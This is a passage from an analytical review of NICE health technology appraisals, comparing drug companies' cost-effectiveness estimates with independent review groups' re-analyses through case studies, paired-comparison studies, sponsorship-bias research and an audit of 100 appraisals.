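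The group ran three statistical tests on the trial data for the time until the disease gets worse and found no significant difference between the drugs. It therefore pooled the patients from both arms and used one curve. The company's limit on treatment was harder to defend, because patients who live longer after their disease gets worse tend to receive more drugs. The limit left out some of the extra cost that followed from eribulin's survival benefit.

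The quality-of-life dispute involved more judgement. The company's weight for patients whose disease had worsened was 0.68, barely below the 0.70 it used for patients with stable disease who were not responding to treatment. The group found this implausible. The company had converted answers from a cancer questionnaire into weights using a formula based on a 1990s trial of patients who had less advanced cancer and had not yet been treated.

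Other revisions corrected plain mistakes, including two logic errors in the drug costs. The group also found that the company's method of projecting survival beyond the trial had slightly underestimated the benefit of eribulin, so not all of the group's criticisms raised the ICER.

At its first meeting, the committee accepted all of the group's changes except the quality-of-life weight, which it thought should lie between the company's value and the group's. A clinical expert told the committee that most patients would still be having active treatment more than eight months after starting eribulin, which undermined the company's limit. The committee provisionally decided against the medicine.

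Eisai then adopted a weight midway between its own and the group's, and raised the treatment limit from eight months to 21. It kept eribulin's benefit in the time until the disease got worse. It also changed the comparator from capecitabine alone to an equal mix of capecitabine and vinorelbine, another chemotherapy drug, which lowered eribulin's treatment costs relative to the comparator's. These four choices gave ICERs between £69,843 and £76,838 when applied separately, and an ICER of £50,808 when combined, just above the limit for end-of-life medicines.

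The committee accepted only the midway weight. It found no evidence for the equal mix of drugs, the 21-month limit or the delay in the disease getting worse. This left an ICER of £69,843, £12,900 below the group's figure but still almost £20,000 over the cost-effectiveness limit. In March 2018 NICE declined to recommend eribulin for these patients. The company's assumptions would have put the medicine at or near the acceptable range, so the decision depended on the committee's preference for the group's assumptions.

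Patients could already receive eribulin after a second course of chemotherapy, and the committee was also concerned that the trial had not tested whether they would do better by having it sooner. Re-running the model could not resolve this. The company sent further analyses of what patients received after the trial treatment, but Fleeman and colleagues thought it difficult to draw firm conclusions from them, and the committee saw no clear benefit in using eribulin earlier.

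### Cenegermin: a model that could not give a reliable answer

The committee could use the company's model for eribulin once the group had corrected it, but the group thought the model for cenegermin was itself unfit for purpose. Cenegermin is an eye drop from the company Dompé for neurotrophic keratitis, a rare disease in which the cornea loses sensitivity and fails to heal. *Cenegermin for Treating Neurotrophic Keratitis* (Fleeman, Mahon and colleagues, 2019) reports that the drops clearly worked in the short term. In two small randomised trials, around 70% of patients given the drops had healed after eight weeks, 31 percentage points more than in the control group in one trial and 40 points more in the other.

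The company claimed that, compared with artificial tears, cenegermin would save the NHS £21,549 and add 0.08 QALYs per patient. Health economists call a treatment dominant when it is both cheaper and more effective than the alternative, and no ICER is needed to show that it is good value.

The savings depended on what happened to patients who did not heal in the first eight weeks. In the company's model, these patients could never achieve lasting healing and visited specialists up to ten times a month for the rest of their lives. Any medicine that healed more patients early would therefore appear to save a lot of money over several decades. When the company stopped the model after five years in one of its own analyses, cenegermin no longer saved money and the ICER was £127,390.

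The assumption that nobody healed later also conflicted with the company's survey of 12 clinical experts, who thought the usual treatments could heal the eye. After the group raised its concerns, the company suggested a lower number of specialist visits. This change alone eliminated the savings and gave an ICER of £22,737. When the group also corrected errors in the quality-of-life weights and the costs of one-off treatments, the ICER rose to £128,453.

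The group described £128,453 as a more accurate version of the company's result within a flawed structure, not as its preferred figure, and thought it was probably still too low. In the model, patients who started on artificial tears still made about 450 specialist visits over a lifetime. The group would have had to rebuild the model to produce a figure it believed, and that was outside its remit.

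Dompé disagreed that the structure was flawed, but after a negative first meeting it sent a revised model in which patients on the usual treatments could heal. It took the chances of healing from its survey, which made most of the usual treatments appear at least 72% effective, much like cenegermin. Several cheaper treatments might therefore be better value than cenegermin, unless the estimates were wrong, in which case the model's results were unreliable. The company also combined the estimates in a way that allowed the chance of healing to exceed 100%.

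The company had also assumed that patients would keep using artificial tears, contact lenses and special eye drops for life, even after their eyes had healed. The group stopped these treatments after a year and made first-year costs the same for healed and unhealed patients. The ICER rose to £302,717. Figures this large are partly due to the small QALY gain. At the company's original gain of 0.08 QALYs, every extra £1,000 of cost adds £12,500 to the ICER.

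The committee did not adopt the £302,717 figure. It concluded that no robust estimate was possible, that the company had probably overestimated the benefits, and that the most likely ICER was above £30,000. NICE refused to recommend cenegermin in July 2018. A better model might not have changed the decision, as Fleeman and colleagues acknowledge, because the trials provided little evidence about patients' eyes beyond the first eight weeks. The committee knew that the disease was rare and hard to model and that patients needed a new treatment, but this did not make up for the missing evidence.

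### Trastuzumab deruxtecan: the committee sides with the company but withholds full approval

In the appraisal of trastuzumab deruxtecan, the Liverpool group advised the committee to disregard both the company's ICER of £47,230 and its own ICERs, which went as high as £78,142. The committee did not follow this advice.

About 95% of the medicine's modelled QALY gain came from longer survival, the outcome with the weakest evidence. So few patients in the main trial had died that Daiichi Sankyo did not think it could project their survival directly. Instead, it took survival data from a trial of an older medicine and scaled them to reflect the new medicine's better early results. The group objected that the patients in the two trials differed in several ways, including how many treatments they had already received.

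Houten and colleagues describe other changes that would have raised or lowered the ICER. The company had assumed that the new medicine would keep reducing the risk of death for the rest of a patient's life, and that patients on it would have a better quality of life before their disease got worse. Dropping either assumption would raise the ICER. The company had also assumed that patients still alive after five years would see an oncologist every month. The group thought visits would be less frequent, which would lower the ICER.

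During technical engagement, the company sent newer trial data. By then 35% of patients had died and median survival was 24.6 months. These data gave the £47,230 figure, which the group reproduced. The group still thought that the survival data were too immature for a reliable estimate and that the company's ICERs were likely to be optimistic.

The committee was closer to the company on three important points:

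- **The trial patients.** The group was concerned that they had received many more earlier treatments than NHS patients would. The committee reasoned that cancer drugs usually work less well with each further round of treatment, so the trial probably understated the benefit for the NHS.
- **The model.** The committee considered its results usable for a decision, although it agreed that the survival estimates were highly uncertain.
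- **The end-of-life criteria.** To qualify, the medicine had to extend life by at least three months. The group did not think the comparisons were strong enough to establish this. The company set the 24.6 months against a median of 18.9 months in the best result from trials of the older drugs, and the committee accepted that a gain of three months was likely.

Because the criteria were met, the higher limit of about £50,000 applied. The company's £47,230 was within it, but this was still not enough for routine approval. The committee thought the company's figure was not implausible, but it said much the same about the group's higher figures and concluded that the true ICER might exceed the limit.

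In May 2021 NICE recommended the medicine only through the Cancer Drugs Fund, which pays for some cancer medicines while researchers collect more data. The evidence alone had not been enough to give patients access, so the company had to supply the medicine at a reduced price and was due to submit new evidence and an updated model at the end of 2023.

The £47,230 includes a confidential discount on trastuzumab deruxtecan. Eribulin, one of the comparators, also had a confidential discount, but Daiichi Sankyo did not know how large it was, so it compared its own discounted price with eribulin's full price. Outside readers cannot work out from the published account what the NHS pays for either medicine, or how much of the outcome depended on the discounts.

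### How typical the cases are

The Liverpool group that reviewed the submissions also wrote the accounts of eribulin, cenegermin and trastuzumab deruxtecan, and two of its researchers co-wrote all three. The accounts include the points on which the committee disagreed with the group, but they present the companies' arguments mostly through the reviewers' summaries. Readers can check those summaries against the submissions and the companies' replies, which NICE publishes with confidential details removed. The rivaroxaban figures come mainly from NICE's guidance.

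These cases show how changing a disputed input, such as the cost of a blood test or a limit on treatment, affected the ICER and the committee's reasoning, but not how often such changes alter decisions. Carroll and colleagues call the rivaroxaban appraisal a typical example of how groups test a company's result, yet it had 21 exploratory analyses, three times the median of seven in reports that contained any. In all four appraisals, the group produced ICERs well above the company's. An appraisal in which the group re-ran the model and found little wrong would give its reviewers much less to write about.

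## Paired comparisons of company and independent estimates

Researchers have compared companies' ICERs with independent ones across dozens of appraisals at a time to see how often they differ and in which direction. The early studies used multiple technology appraisals, in which an independent assessment group built its own model.

### NICE's first appraisals

Miners, Garau and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness submitted to the National Institute for Clinical Excellence*, reviewed NICE's first 62 appraisals and found 27 with ICERs they could compare. In one pair from each appraisal, the company's ICER was lower than the assessment group's in 21 cases, the same in two and higher in four. If companies and assessment groups were equally likely to produce the higher figure, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 4 would occur less than once in 1,000 times.

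The paper's abstract also gives a larger count that conflicts with this one. Across 54 pairs, several of them from the same appraisal, the company's ICER was lower in 25, the same in 29 and higher in none. The abstract describes the 27 pairs as a restricted version of the 54, but the company's ICER was higher in four of the 27, which is impossible if it was higher in none of the 54. Averaging the ICERs within each appraisal would not produce higher ones either. The researchers may have treated small differences as ties in the larger count, though the abstract does not say so. The reported probabilities also suggest a change of method. A simple test of 25 against none would give a probability of about 6 in 100 million, but the abstract reports only that it was below 1 in 100.

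The count of one pair per appraisal is safer to use, because its reported probability matches the figures and it does not give extra weight to an appraisal that produced many pairs from the same two models. But it shows only the direction of the gap, so a company's ICER £50 below the assessment group's counts the same as one £50,000 below.

### Where the gap arises

Chauhan, Miners and Fischer (2007), in *Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions*, tried to find out which part of the calculation caused the difference between company and independent estimates. They started from the first 82 appraisals, including the 62 in the earlier study, and two of the three researchers had also worked on that study. Their results therefore extend the earlier study but don't independently confirm it.

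The researchers had to leave out 50 appraisals. In 24 of these, the company had produced an ICER but the assessment group had not. In others, the company had not produced one, the two sides had measured health in different units, or the documents did not break the ICER down. For the 32 appraisals they kept, the researchers compared the four numbers that make up an ICER, which are the costs and health benefits of the new treatment and of the comparator. If an appraisal had several versions of a number, they averaged them.

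The gaps could not simply be averaged across appraisals, because a difference of £500 might be large for a blood pressure tablet and trivial for a cancer drug. The comparison therefore used a sign test, which ignores the size of each difference and counts only whose figure was higher. For example, companies estimated a larger health gain than the assessment groups in 21 of 29 appraisals. If each side were equally likely to give the higher figure, companies would do so in 21 or more of 29 appraisals only about 1.2% of the time.

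| Estimate | Company's figure higher | Direction that lowers the ICER | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of new treatment | 8 of 32 | Lower | 0.4% |
| Extra benefit of new treatment | 21 of 29 | Higher | 1.2% |
| Total cost of new treatment | 9 of 32 | Lower | 1.0% |
| Total cost of comparator | 14 of 32 | Higher | 29.8% |
| Total benefit of new treatment | 13 of 29 | Higher | 35.5% |
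| Total benefit of comparator | 7 of 29 | Lower | 0.4% |

The rows on benefit cover only 29 appraisals because the other three assumed equal benefit and compared costs alone. The probabilities include lopsided results in one direction only. Doubling them to allow for both directions still leaves the four lowest under 5%, the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

Companies gave lower estimates than the assessment groups of how well patients would do on the old treatment, which makes the new one look better. They also gave lower estimates of what the new treatment would cost. They did not generally claim better results for their own products than the assessment groups did. The company's figures were more favourable on both extra cost and extra benefit in 15 of the 29 appraisals, and less favourable on both in only two.

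Chauhan and colleagues suggested that reviewers pay particular attention to the comparator's benefits and the new treatment's cost. This is a reasonable place to start, but individual appraisals may differ from the average. In the rivaroxaban appraisal, for example, the biggest dispute was about the comparator's cost, for which the study found no consistent difference between company and independent estimates.

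#### Differences of scale

Two models can also give different totals but the same value for money. Suppose that in both, a new treatment costs £10,000 a year more than the old one and adds 0.5 QALYs a year, but one model covers five years and the other ten. Ignoring discounting, the ten-year model gives twice the extra cost and twice the extra benefit, but both give an ICER of £20,000 per QALY. A researcher who compared only the costs might think the five-year model had left something out.

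If differences of this kind explained the results, a company that estimated a lower cost than the assessment group would usually estimate a lower benefit too. Chauhan and colleagues found no such pattern for extra costs and benefits, which differed in the same direction in 12 appraisals and in opposite directions in 17. They did find it for the new treatment's total costs and benefits, which differed in the same direction in 20 of 29 appraisals. By chance alone, 20 or more would do so about 3% of the time.

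The paper's text attributes this result to the comparator, but its table shows that the figures are for the new treatment. This matters because the new treatment's cost was one of the two totals that differed significantly between companies and assessment groups. In 14 of the 29 appraisals, the company's model gave the new treatment both a lower cost and a lower benefit than the assessment group's did, as it might if it followed patients for less time or assumed milder disease. The comparator's figures showed no sign of this pattern, so the finding that companies gave the comparator a lower benefit is firmer. Chauhan and colleagues considered the evidence for such an effect of scale weak overall. They also found no consistent difference in how long the models followed patients. The company's model followed them for longer in 12 of 30 appraisals, for less time in nine and for the same time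 in nine.

#### Why the researchers stopped there

Chauhan and colleagues hoped to trace the gap to specific inputs, such as drug prices or the risk of a disease getting worse. They dropped every input except the length of the model, because the two models in each appraisal often had very different structures and the reports did not always describe methods and results well. If one model has four health states and the other has seven, an input in one may have no equivalent in the other.

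Even identifying each side's base case sometimes took judgement. When in doubt, the researchers chose the reading that brought the two estimates closer, so they may have understated the gap. They also noted that NICE's committees face the same task whenever they have to explain why they trust one model more than another.

The researchers had ties to both the drug industry and NICE. Chauhan worked for the Office of Health Economics, which was partly funded by the drug companies' trade association. NICE funded Fischer's post, and Miners was a former NICE employee who sat on its appraisal committee.

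### Cancer drugs in Canada

The cause of a gap between company and independent estimates is easier to trace when both sides use the same model. In Canada, a company that wants public drug plans to pay for a cancer medicine submits a model to the pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review. A panel of independent health economists then changes the model and re-runs it, much as a NICE review group would. The panel gives a low and a high estimate of the ICER, often without a single best figure.

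*Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* (Saluja, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) compares the two sets of ratios for 73 uses of cancer drugs, drawn from 149 submissions between 2011 and 2018. It excludes submissions in which the manufacturer's or the reviewers' figures were missing or redacted. Canada has no official cost-effectiveness threshold, so the paper counts how many of the 73 uses would be good value at three possible thresholds.

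| | Company | Panel's low estimate | Panel's high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ICER (Canadian dollars per QALY) | $134,241 | $166,382 | $365,018 |
| Good value at $50,000 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Good value at $100,000 | 25 | 16 | 4 |
| Good value at $150,000 | 49 | 35 | 12 |

The panel's low estimates averaged 24% more than the companies' estimates, and its high estimates averaged 2.7 times as much. Four drugs inflate the second figure because the panel's high estimate for each was more than $500,000 above the company's.

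The company's ICER was below the panel's low estimate in 52 cases, equal to it in four and above it in 14. These make up 70 of the 73 cases. The researchers excluded two in which one of the models gave no numerical ICER, which leaves one unaccounted for. The company's ICER was below the panel's high estimate in every case, but this is less revealing because the panel intended that figure as an upper limit. Only 19 of the 73 company ICERs fell within the panel's range.

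The two sides largely agreed about extra costs, and the gap came mainly from the QALY gain. In the early NICE appraisals, by contrast, companies also gave lower costs. Saluja and colleagues cite NICE results from another paper that seem to support their own. In those results, companies reported higher extra costs in 25% of cases and higher extra benefits in 72%. These percentages match Chauhan and colleagues' 8 of 32 and 21 of 29, so they probably come from the same appraisals.

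The panel most often objected that the model's time horizon was too long. It raised this for 50 of the 73 uses and shortened the horizon in 49. Some companies had projected that a few patients would survive for 30 or 40 years, which the panel considered clinically implausible. Shortening the horizon removes the QALYs these patients gain in later years, which raises the ICER.

This correction is open to dispute. Guidelines usually ask for a model that covers patients' whole lives, and experts disagree about how long that is for each cancer. If some patients do live for decades, a shorter model leaves out a real benefit. Since the panel made this change for two-thirds of the drugs, part of the Canadian gap depends on whether its view of long-term survival is right. Saluja and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown the panel's re-runs to be a gold standard.

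### Sponsorship and published analyses

Companies and independent researchers also publish cost-effectiveness analyses in journals, outside any appraisal. In *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, Xie and Zhou (2022) compared 8,192 of these analyses, published between 1976 and 2021, from a registry at Tufts University. Industry had paid for all or part of 2,437 of them.

About 78% of the sponsored analyses reported an ICER below $50,000 per QALY, compared with 65% of the unsponsored ones. Among the 5,877 analyses in which the new treatment was both more effective and more expensive, sponsored ICERs were 33% lower on average (margin of error 26% to 40%), after adjustment for the disease, type of treatment, region and several features of the method.

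Earlier work had suggested the same. *Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (2006) reviewed 494 analyses published up to the end of 2001. Bell reports in *Industry sponsored bias in cost effectiveness analyses* that industry-funded studies were more than twice as likely as others to give an ICER below $20,000.

These are not paired comparisons, because a sponsored analysis of a new cancer drug may have no unsponsored counterpart. Nearly three-quarters of the sponsored analyses covered drugs, compared with just over a third of the rest. Statistical adjustment can only partly account for such differences. For example, Xie and Zhou could not tell from the registry whether an analysis had used an appropriate comparator. Companies can also sponsor studies of their most promising products and leave disappointing results unpublished, which would lower the average sponsored ICER even if nobody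 chose favourable assumptions. A company that wants a NICE recommendation has less freedom to do this, because it has to submit an analysis whatever the result.

Xie and Zhou found a significant gap among analyses built on models but not among those that calculated costs and benefits directly from the patients in a trial. They suggest that models give sponsors more choice over inputs and projections, which fits the kinds of dispute seen in NICE appraisals. The evidence is limited, however, because there were far fewer trial-based analyses, so the researchers could have missed a real difference among them. About 90% of both sponsored and unsponsored analyses used models, according to *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, an article critical of modelling in this field.

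The registry's staff rate each analysis from 0 to 7 for its methods and reporting. A larger share of sponsored analyses than of others scored above 5, but the difference in ICERs between the two groups was still significant among analyses that scored above 3. A reviewer who checked only whether an analysis followed good practice and was clearly reported could therefore miss the choices that make a product look like better value.

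### Which estimate is closer to the truth

These studies compare company estimates with independent ones, and none compares either with the true ICER. Suppose a company's estimate is £24,000, the independent estimate is £36,000 and the true ICER is £30,000. Both estimates are wrong by £6,000, but anyone who treated the independent one as correct would conclude that the company's was wrong by £12,000.

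Independent groups could well err towards caution, as the industry often complains. Their job is to look for weaknesses in the company's case, and they may leave out benefits that nobody has yet demonstrated. If patients were still doing better on the new medicine when the trial ended, the assumption that the advantage stopped that day is also a guess and is probably pessimistic.

In the early NICE appraisals, the company and independent estimates came from separate models. Two competent teams can choose different health states, data and patient groups without either favouring a result, and their ICERs will differ. These differences make the gap hard to trace, as Chauhan and colleagues found. But they should raise the company's figure about as often as they lower it, so they do not easily explain a split of 21 to 4. The Canadian results also show a gap when both sides work from one model.

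Xie and Zhou's results make it harder to attribute the whole gap to cautious reviewers. Researchers who publish an unsponsored analysis usually aren't checking a company's submission, so they have less reason to look for ways to raise its ICER, but their figures were still higher on average. Each comparison has a different weakness, and a tendency for companies to choose favourable assumptions would explain the gap in all of them. The size of that bias is much less certain, because the Canadian gap alone ranges from 24% to 172% depending on which of the panel's averages is used.

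Better evidence would have to come from patients' later outcomes. Nobody can observe the true ICER, since it depends on how the same patients would have done on the other treatment, but researchers can check parts of the forecast. Saluja and colleagues suggest that companies compare their survival projections with later, more complete trial data. Van Staa, Leufkens and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparison of Cost Effectiveness Using Data from Randomized Trials or Actual Clinical Practice*, compared the estimated cost-effectiveness of selective Cox-2 inhibitors, a type of anti-inflammatory painkiller, in routine care with predictions from trials. Settling the question here would require scoring both the company's and the reviewers' forecasts against later results for many medicines.

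Adding a standard percentage to every company's ICER would widen some of the disagreements. The company's figure was lower in about three-quarters of the comparisons in each country, counting one pair per NICE appraisal and using the Canadian panel's low estimate, but it was higher in four of the 27 NICE pairs and 14 of the 70 Canadian ones. A standard mark-up would also penalise companies that had chosen careful assumptions, and give the others a reason to start from a lower figure. Miners and colleagues concluded only that NICE's committee has to decide which evaluations, or which parts of them, deserve more trust.

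## What audits of appraisal documents show about errors and influence

The paired comparisons measure the gap between company and independent ICERs but don't show what the committee did with the two figures. Other researchers have studied this by going through the documents of many appraisals and recording what each review group changed, what the committee cited and what it decided.

The largest of these audits covers 100 single technology appraisals that NICE completed between September 2009 and September 2014. Kaltenthaler, Carroll and colleagues (2016) published the full results in *The use of exploratory analyses*. The same team analysed parts of the data in two shorter papers. Carroll and colleagues examined the types of analysis and their influence, and Kaltenthaler and colleagues examined how often groups re-ran the models.

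### How the researchers coded 100 appraisals

NICE asked for the study to understand how the groups carry out these analyses. The researchers read more than 400 documents from the 100 most recently completed appraisals. For each appraisal, they looked at the group's report, the clarification letter and the company's reply, the first draft guidance if there was one, and the final guidance. NICE supplied the unredacted reports that its committees had used, so the researchers could see confidential figures that outside readers cannot.

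Counting the exploratory analyses in a report took some judgement. In the appraisal of dabigatran, the group tried three equally justified sources for the cost of warfarin blood tests and got three nearly identical ICERs. The researchers counted these as one analysis, for a total of 14 in that appraisal, but acknowledged that they could have counted them as three.

Teams at the universities of Sheffield and York coded the 100 reports, 31 of which had been written by the two universities' own review groups. To reduce bias, each team coded the reports by the other university's group. The double-checking was less independent, because two researchers, both then at Sheffield, did more than 90% of it and so almost certainly checked some of Sheffield's own 13 reports. All nine authors had worked for NICE.

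The researchers argued that they needed inside knowledge to interpret such technical documents, which is reasonable. But it means that people who do these reviews decided what counted as influence, and they were working at the request of the body that uses the reviews. Their counts are more useful than their general verdict that the groups' work is "highly influential".

### What the groups changed

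Of the 100 reports, 93 contained at least one exploratory analysis. Those 93 contained 798 analyses in total, with a median of seven per report and a maximum of 29. The researchers sorted the analyses into errors, violations of NICE's rules or good practice, matters of judgement, and new base cases.

| Type of analysis | Reports with at least one | Share of the 93 reports | Share of all 100 reports |
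|---|---|---|---|
| Matter of judgement | 83 | 89% | 83% |
| Group's own base case | 45 | 48% | 45% |
| Error fixed | 33 | 35% | 33% |
| Violation corrected | 17 | 18% | 17% |

The published percentages are shares of the 93 reports. When Carroll and colleagues discuss the results, they apply the 35% and 18% to the whole sample, which slightly overstates how common errors and violations were. The table also counts reports rather than analyses. A report that fixed one error and tested 20 matters of judgement counts once in each row, so these figures don't show how many of the 798 analyses corrected mistakes.

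The line between an error and a violation was not always clear. In the pemetrexed appraisal, the company had discounted some later costs and QALYs twice. The group called this an error, but the researchers gave it as an example of a violation. Correcting it lowered the ICER from £33,732 to £32,091, which shows that mistakes can work against the company that makes them. A separate correction to how the model estimated benefits between fixed points in time raised the ICER to £34,860. The two most influential changes in that appraisal were the group's removal of a limit on how many cycles of treatment a patient could receive and a change to the quality-of-life weights.

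Groups drew on outside sources as well as their own opinions for alternative values. Of the 86 reports for which the researchers recorded data sources, 69 used published literature, 33 used data from the company and 15 used advice from clinicians. Nearly every analysis followed from a criticism that the group had explained earlier in its report. One exception was the appraisal of imatinib for a type of stomach and bowel tumour, where the group tried quality-of-life weights of 0.95 and 0.90 without having raised the issue in its critique.

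Companies often had no warning of these analyses. Groups had raised or hinted at the issue in their clarification letters for only 287 of the 798 analyses (36%). At the time, a group had only two weeks to read a submission and send its questions. Kaltenthaler and colleagues suggested that with more time, groups could ask better questions and companies could run more of the analyses themselves.

### Reports without any re-runs

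Kaltenthaler and colleagues report that in five of the seven appraisals without exploratory analyses, the group did not re-run the company's model because it thought the model had serious flaws. In a sixth, of capecitabine for stomach cancer, the company had presented no ICER. In the seventh, of the heart failure medicine ivabradine, the group did not re-run the model because it was satisfied with the company's work.

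In the appraisal of afatinib, a lung cancer medicine, the group found major problems and some minor ones. It chose not to correct the minor ones and calculate their combined effect because it thought that doing so "would give misleading credibility" to the company's ICERs. Instead, it listed its preferred values so that the committee could compare them with the company's.

A study that measured disagreement only by the change in the ICER would not distinguish these five reports from the ivabradine report, so it would miss some of the most critical reviews.

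### Differences between review groups

The number of analyses depended heavily on which group wrote the report. The averages below include reports with no analyses.

| Review group | Reports | Average number of analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Sheffield | 13 | 11.4 |
| BMJ | 8 | 10.4 |
| York | 18 | 9.6 |
| Exeter | 4 | 9.5 |
| Southampton | 10 | 9.1 |
| Warwick | 5 | 8.8 |
| Aberdeen | 11 | 6.5 |
| Liverpool | 17 | 5.6 |
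| Kleijnen Systematic Reviews | 7 | 5.3 |
| West Midlands | 7 | 2.3 |

The highest group average was five times the lowest. The West Midlands group stopped doing this work in 2010, but among the remaining groups the highest average was still about twice the lowest.

Kaltenthaler and colleagues looked for other explanations and found no clear pattern by disease, year or the company's ICER. Among the submissions that groups re-ran at all, they ran eight or more analyses on 41% of those with an ICER of £20,000 or less and on 45% of those with a higher one.

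The differences between groups are difficult to interpret because each group reviewed different submissions. A group has less to do when the company has already tested its assumptions thoroughly. The number of analyses also varied widely within a single group. In 2011, for example, Sheffield's five reports each contained between 3 and 19. The researchers had too few reports to separate the effect of the group from the effects of the disease, the year and the quality of the submission. Giving the same submission to two groups would test the group's effect directly, but the researchers did not do this.

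The number of analyses is also a poor measure of how tough a group is. Liverpool's average number of analyses was among the lowest, but its ten revisions in the later eribulin appraisal more than doubled the company's ICER. Another group might run 20 analyses that each change the ICER by a few pounds.

### What counted as influence

The researchers recorded that a group's exploratory analyses had influenced a recommendation only if the guidance explicitly cited one of them, or its ICER, in connection with that recommendation. One citation was enough, however many analyses the group had run.

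| | Draft guidance | Final guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Documents from appraisals with exploratory analyses | 76 | 93 |
| Mentioned at least one analysis | 74 (97%) | 87 (94%) |
| Recommendation clearly influenced by at least one | 55 (72%) | 44 (47%) |

The numbers of documents differ because the committee went straight to final guidance in 19 of the 100 appraisals. Review groups had re-run the model in 17 of those 19.

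These percentages do not show how many decisions the groups reversed. Suppose a company submits an ICER of £45,000, the group calculates £60,000, and the committee will accept no more than £30,000. If the committee refuses the medicine and cites the £60,000, the researchers would record an influence, although the company's own figure would have led to the same decision. In 48 of the 81 appraisals with draft guidance, the company's own ICER was already above £20,000, the lower end of NICE's range at the time.

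The group's work could also influence a committee in the company's favour. In the appraisal of dronedarone, a medicine for an irregular heartbeat, the group changed assumptions about where treatment would start and about patients' quality of life, and found that neither change made much difference to the results. A committee could cite such a finding in support of the company's case.

The definition can also miss real influence. A committee might adopt one of the group's assumptions without citing the analysis behind it, or a company might correct its model after reading the group's report, leaving nothing for the committee to cite.

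#### What happened to the companies' ICERs

Researchers cannot count reversed decisions from the documents, because these do not show what each committee would have decided without the group's report. They can, however, count how many of the companies' lower ICERs remained in the draft guidance.

| Company's ICER | Committee preferred £20,000 or less | Committee preferred more than £20,000 | Committee gave no preferred figure |
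|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 or less (33 appraisals) | 9 | 4 | 20 |
| More than £20,000 (48 appraisals) | 0 | 35 | 13 |

Of the 33 companies that claimed an ICER of £20,000 or less, only nine still had a figure in that range after the committee's first look. In four cases the committee replaced the company's figure with one above £20,000, and in the other 20 it did not settle on any figure. The review therefore seems to have cast doubt on companies' estimates, as it did with the first rivaroxaban model, much more often than it produced an accepted alternative.

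Kaltenthaler and colleagues attribute the committees' higher ICERs mainly to the groups' analyses. They are probably right, but committee members and clinical experts also raise objections, and the table does not separate their effect from the groups'. The table also does not show large changes above £20,000. If a company submitted an ICER of £22,000 and the committee preferred £60,000, the appraisal would appear among the 35 in the second row.

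### From the draft to the final decision

Part of the fall in influence from 72% to 47% may come from comparing different sets of appraisals, because the final figure includes the 17 that had exploratory analyses but no draft. If the groups influenced none of those 17 decisions, they influenced 44 of the other 76 (58%). If they influenced all 17, they influenced 27 of the other 76 (36%). Influence fell after the draft in both cases, but the published percentages do not show by exactly how much.

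The main reason for the fall is that companies sent new work, which they did in 60 of the 81 appraisals with a draft (74%, although both papers print 71%). In 58 of the 60, the draft had been a refusal or a "minded no", meaning the committee was inclined to refuse but wanted more information. The committee issued a "minded no" for the lung cancer medicine gefitinib and asked the company for different survival projections, revised chemotherapy costs, and other assumptions about how common the relevant gene mutation was and what it cost to test for it. More often, committees made no specific request, and companies responded to the refusal on their own initiative.

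When the committee made its final decision, it was often considering a newer model than the one the group had first re-run. The researchers assumed that the group had reviewed the newer model too, but they counted only the group's original analyses as a possible influence. In the rivaroxaban appraisal, the upper end of the committee's final range came from the group's re-run of the company's second model, so a citation of that result would not have counted. The 47% therefore leaves out much of the groups' later work, as well as the indirect effect of their early criticisms on the assumptions that companies used next.

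#### Whose ICER the committee preferred

The researchers also recorded the source of the committee's preferred ICER at each stage.

| Source of preferred ICER | Draft guidance (81) | Final guidance (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Review group | 29 (36%) | 27 (27%) |
| Company | 9 (11%) | 23 (23%) |
| Both | 7 (9%) | 17 (17%) |
| No preferred figure | 31 (38%) | 24 (24%) |
| Unclear | 5 (6%) | 9 (9%) |

Committees accepted companies' figures more often in the final guidance than at the earlier stage, but they relied on the groups' figures just as often. The apparent move away from the groups' figures disappears when the "both" row is added to each side. Counted that way, a company's ICER was among those the committee preferred in 20% of documents at the earlier stage and 40% at the final stage, and a group's ICER was among them in 44% at both stages.

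Some of the companies' gain probably comes from the 19 appraisals that had no draft. The company's original ICER was £20,000 or less in 15 of them, and the committee recommended the medicine in all 19. These appraisals appear only in the final column and could account for all 14 additional cases in which the committee preferred the company's figure alone.

#### How refusals became recommendations

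Of the 81 drafts, 14 were positive, compared with 72 of the 100 final decisions. This comparison also exaggerates the change, because the final decisions include 19 appraisals that had no draft. Among the 81 appraisals with a draft, positive recommendations rose from 14 to 53. No positive draft became a refusal, and 39 of the 67 negative drafts (58%) ended in a recommendation.

Some of these recommendations were narrower than the company had wanted. NICE calls a recommendation "optimised" when it covers only some of the patients for whom the medicine is licensed. Among the 81 appraisals, optimised recommendations rose from 4 in the drafts to 20 in the final guidance. A committee that rejects a medicine for all licensed patients may still find it good value for those who benefit most.

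Companies can also cut the price. In 23 appraisals, after a negative draft, the company offered a patient access scheme, an agreement that in effect lowers what the NHS pays. NICE then recommended the medicine in 15 of these (65%).

This does not show that the discount caused the change, because 24 (55%) of the 44 negative drafts that were not followed by a new discount also became recommendations. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance in a sample this small. Ten of the 44 companies had offered a discount from the start, but of the other 34 appraisals, which had no recorded scheme, 18 also ended in a recommendation. The comparison may understate the effect of discounts, because companies have most reason to offer one when their medicine is furthest from being good value. Price cuts probably explain part of the shift, but revised models, new evidence and narrower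 patient groups must explain much of the rest.

A first refusal was therefore often a stage in a negotiation. Even when NICE eventually recommended a medicine, the group's criticisms could have helped the NHS by leading to a lower price or by keeping the medicine from patients who would gain little from it. A count of refusals would miss both effects.

#### ICERs above the usual range

NICE sometimes recommended medicines with a higher ICER. The researchers recorded a preferred ICER above £30,000 in 36 of the final decisions, and NICE recommended the medicine in 17 of these. It also recommended 12 of the 21 medicines for which the committee gave no preferred figure. Carroll and colleagues describe all 29 recommendations as having an ICER above £30,000, but the breakdown in Kaltenthaler and colleagues' full report shows that this is true of only the first 17.

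Special treatment for end-of-life medicines explains only some of these decisions, because only nine of the 72 medicines that NICE recommended met the end-of-life criteria. For the rest, committees must have had other reasons to accept a high or uncertain ICER. A review group could therefore raise an ICER to well above £30,000, and have the committee accept its figure, without changing the decision.

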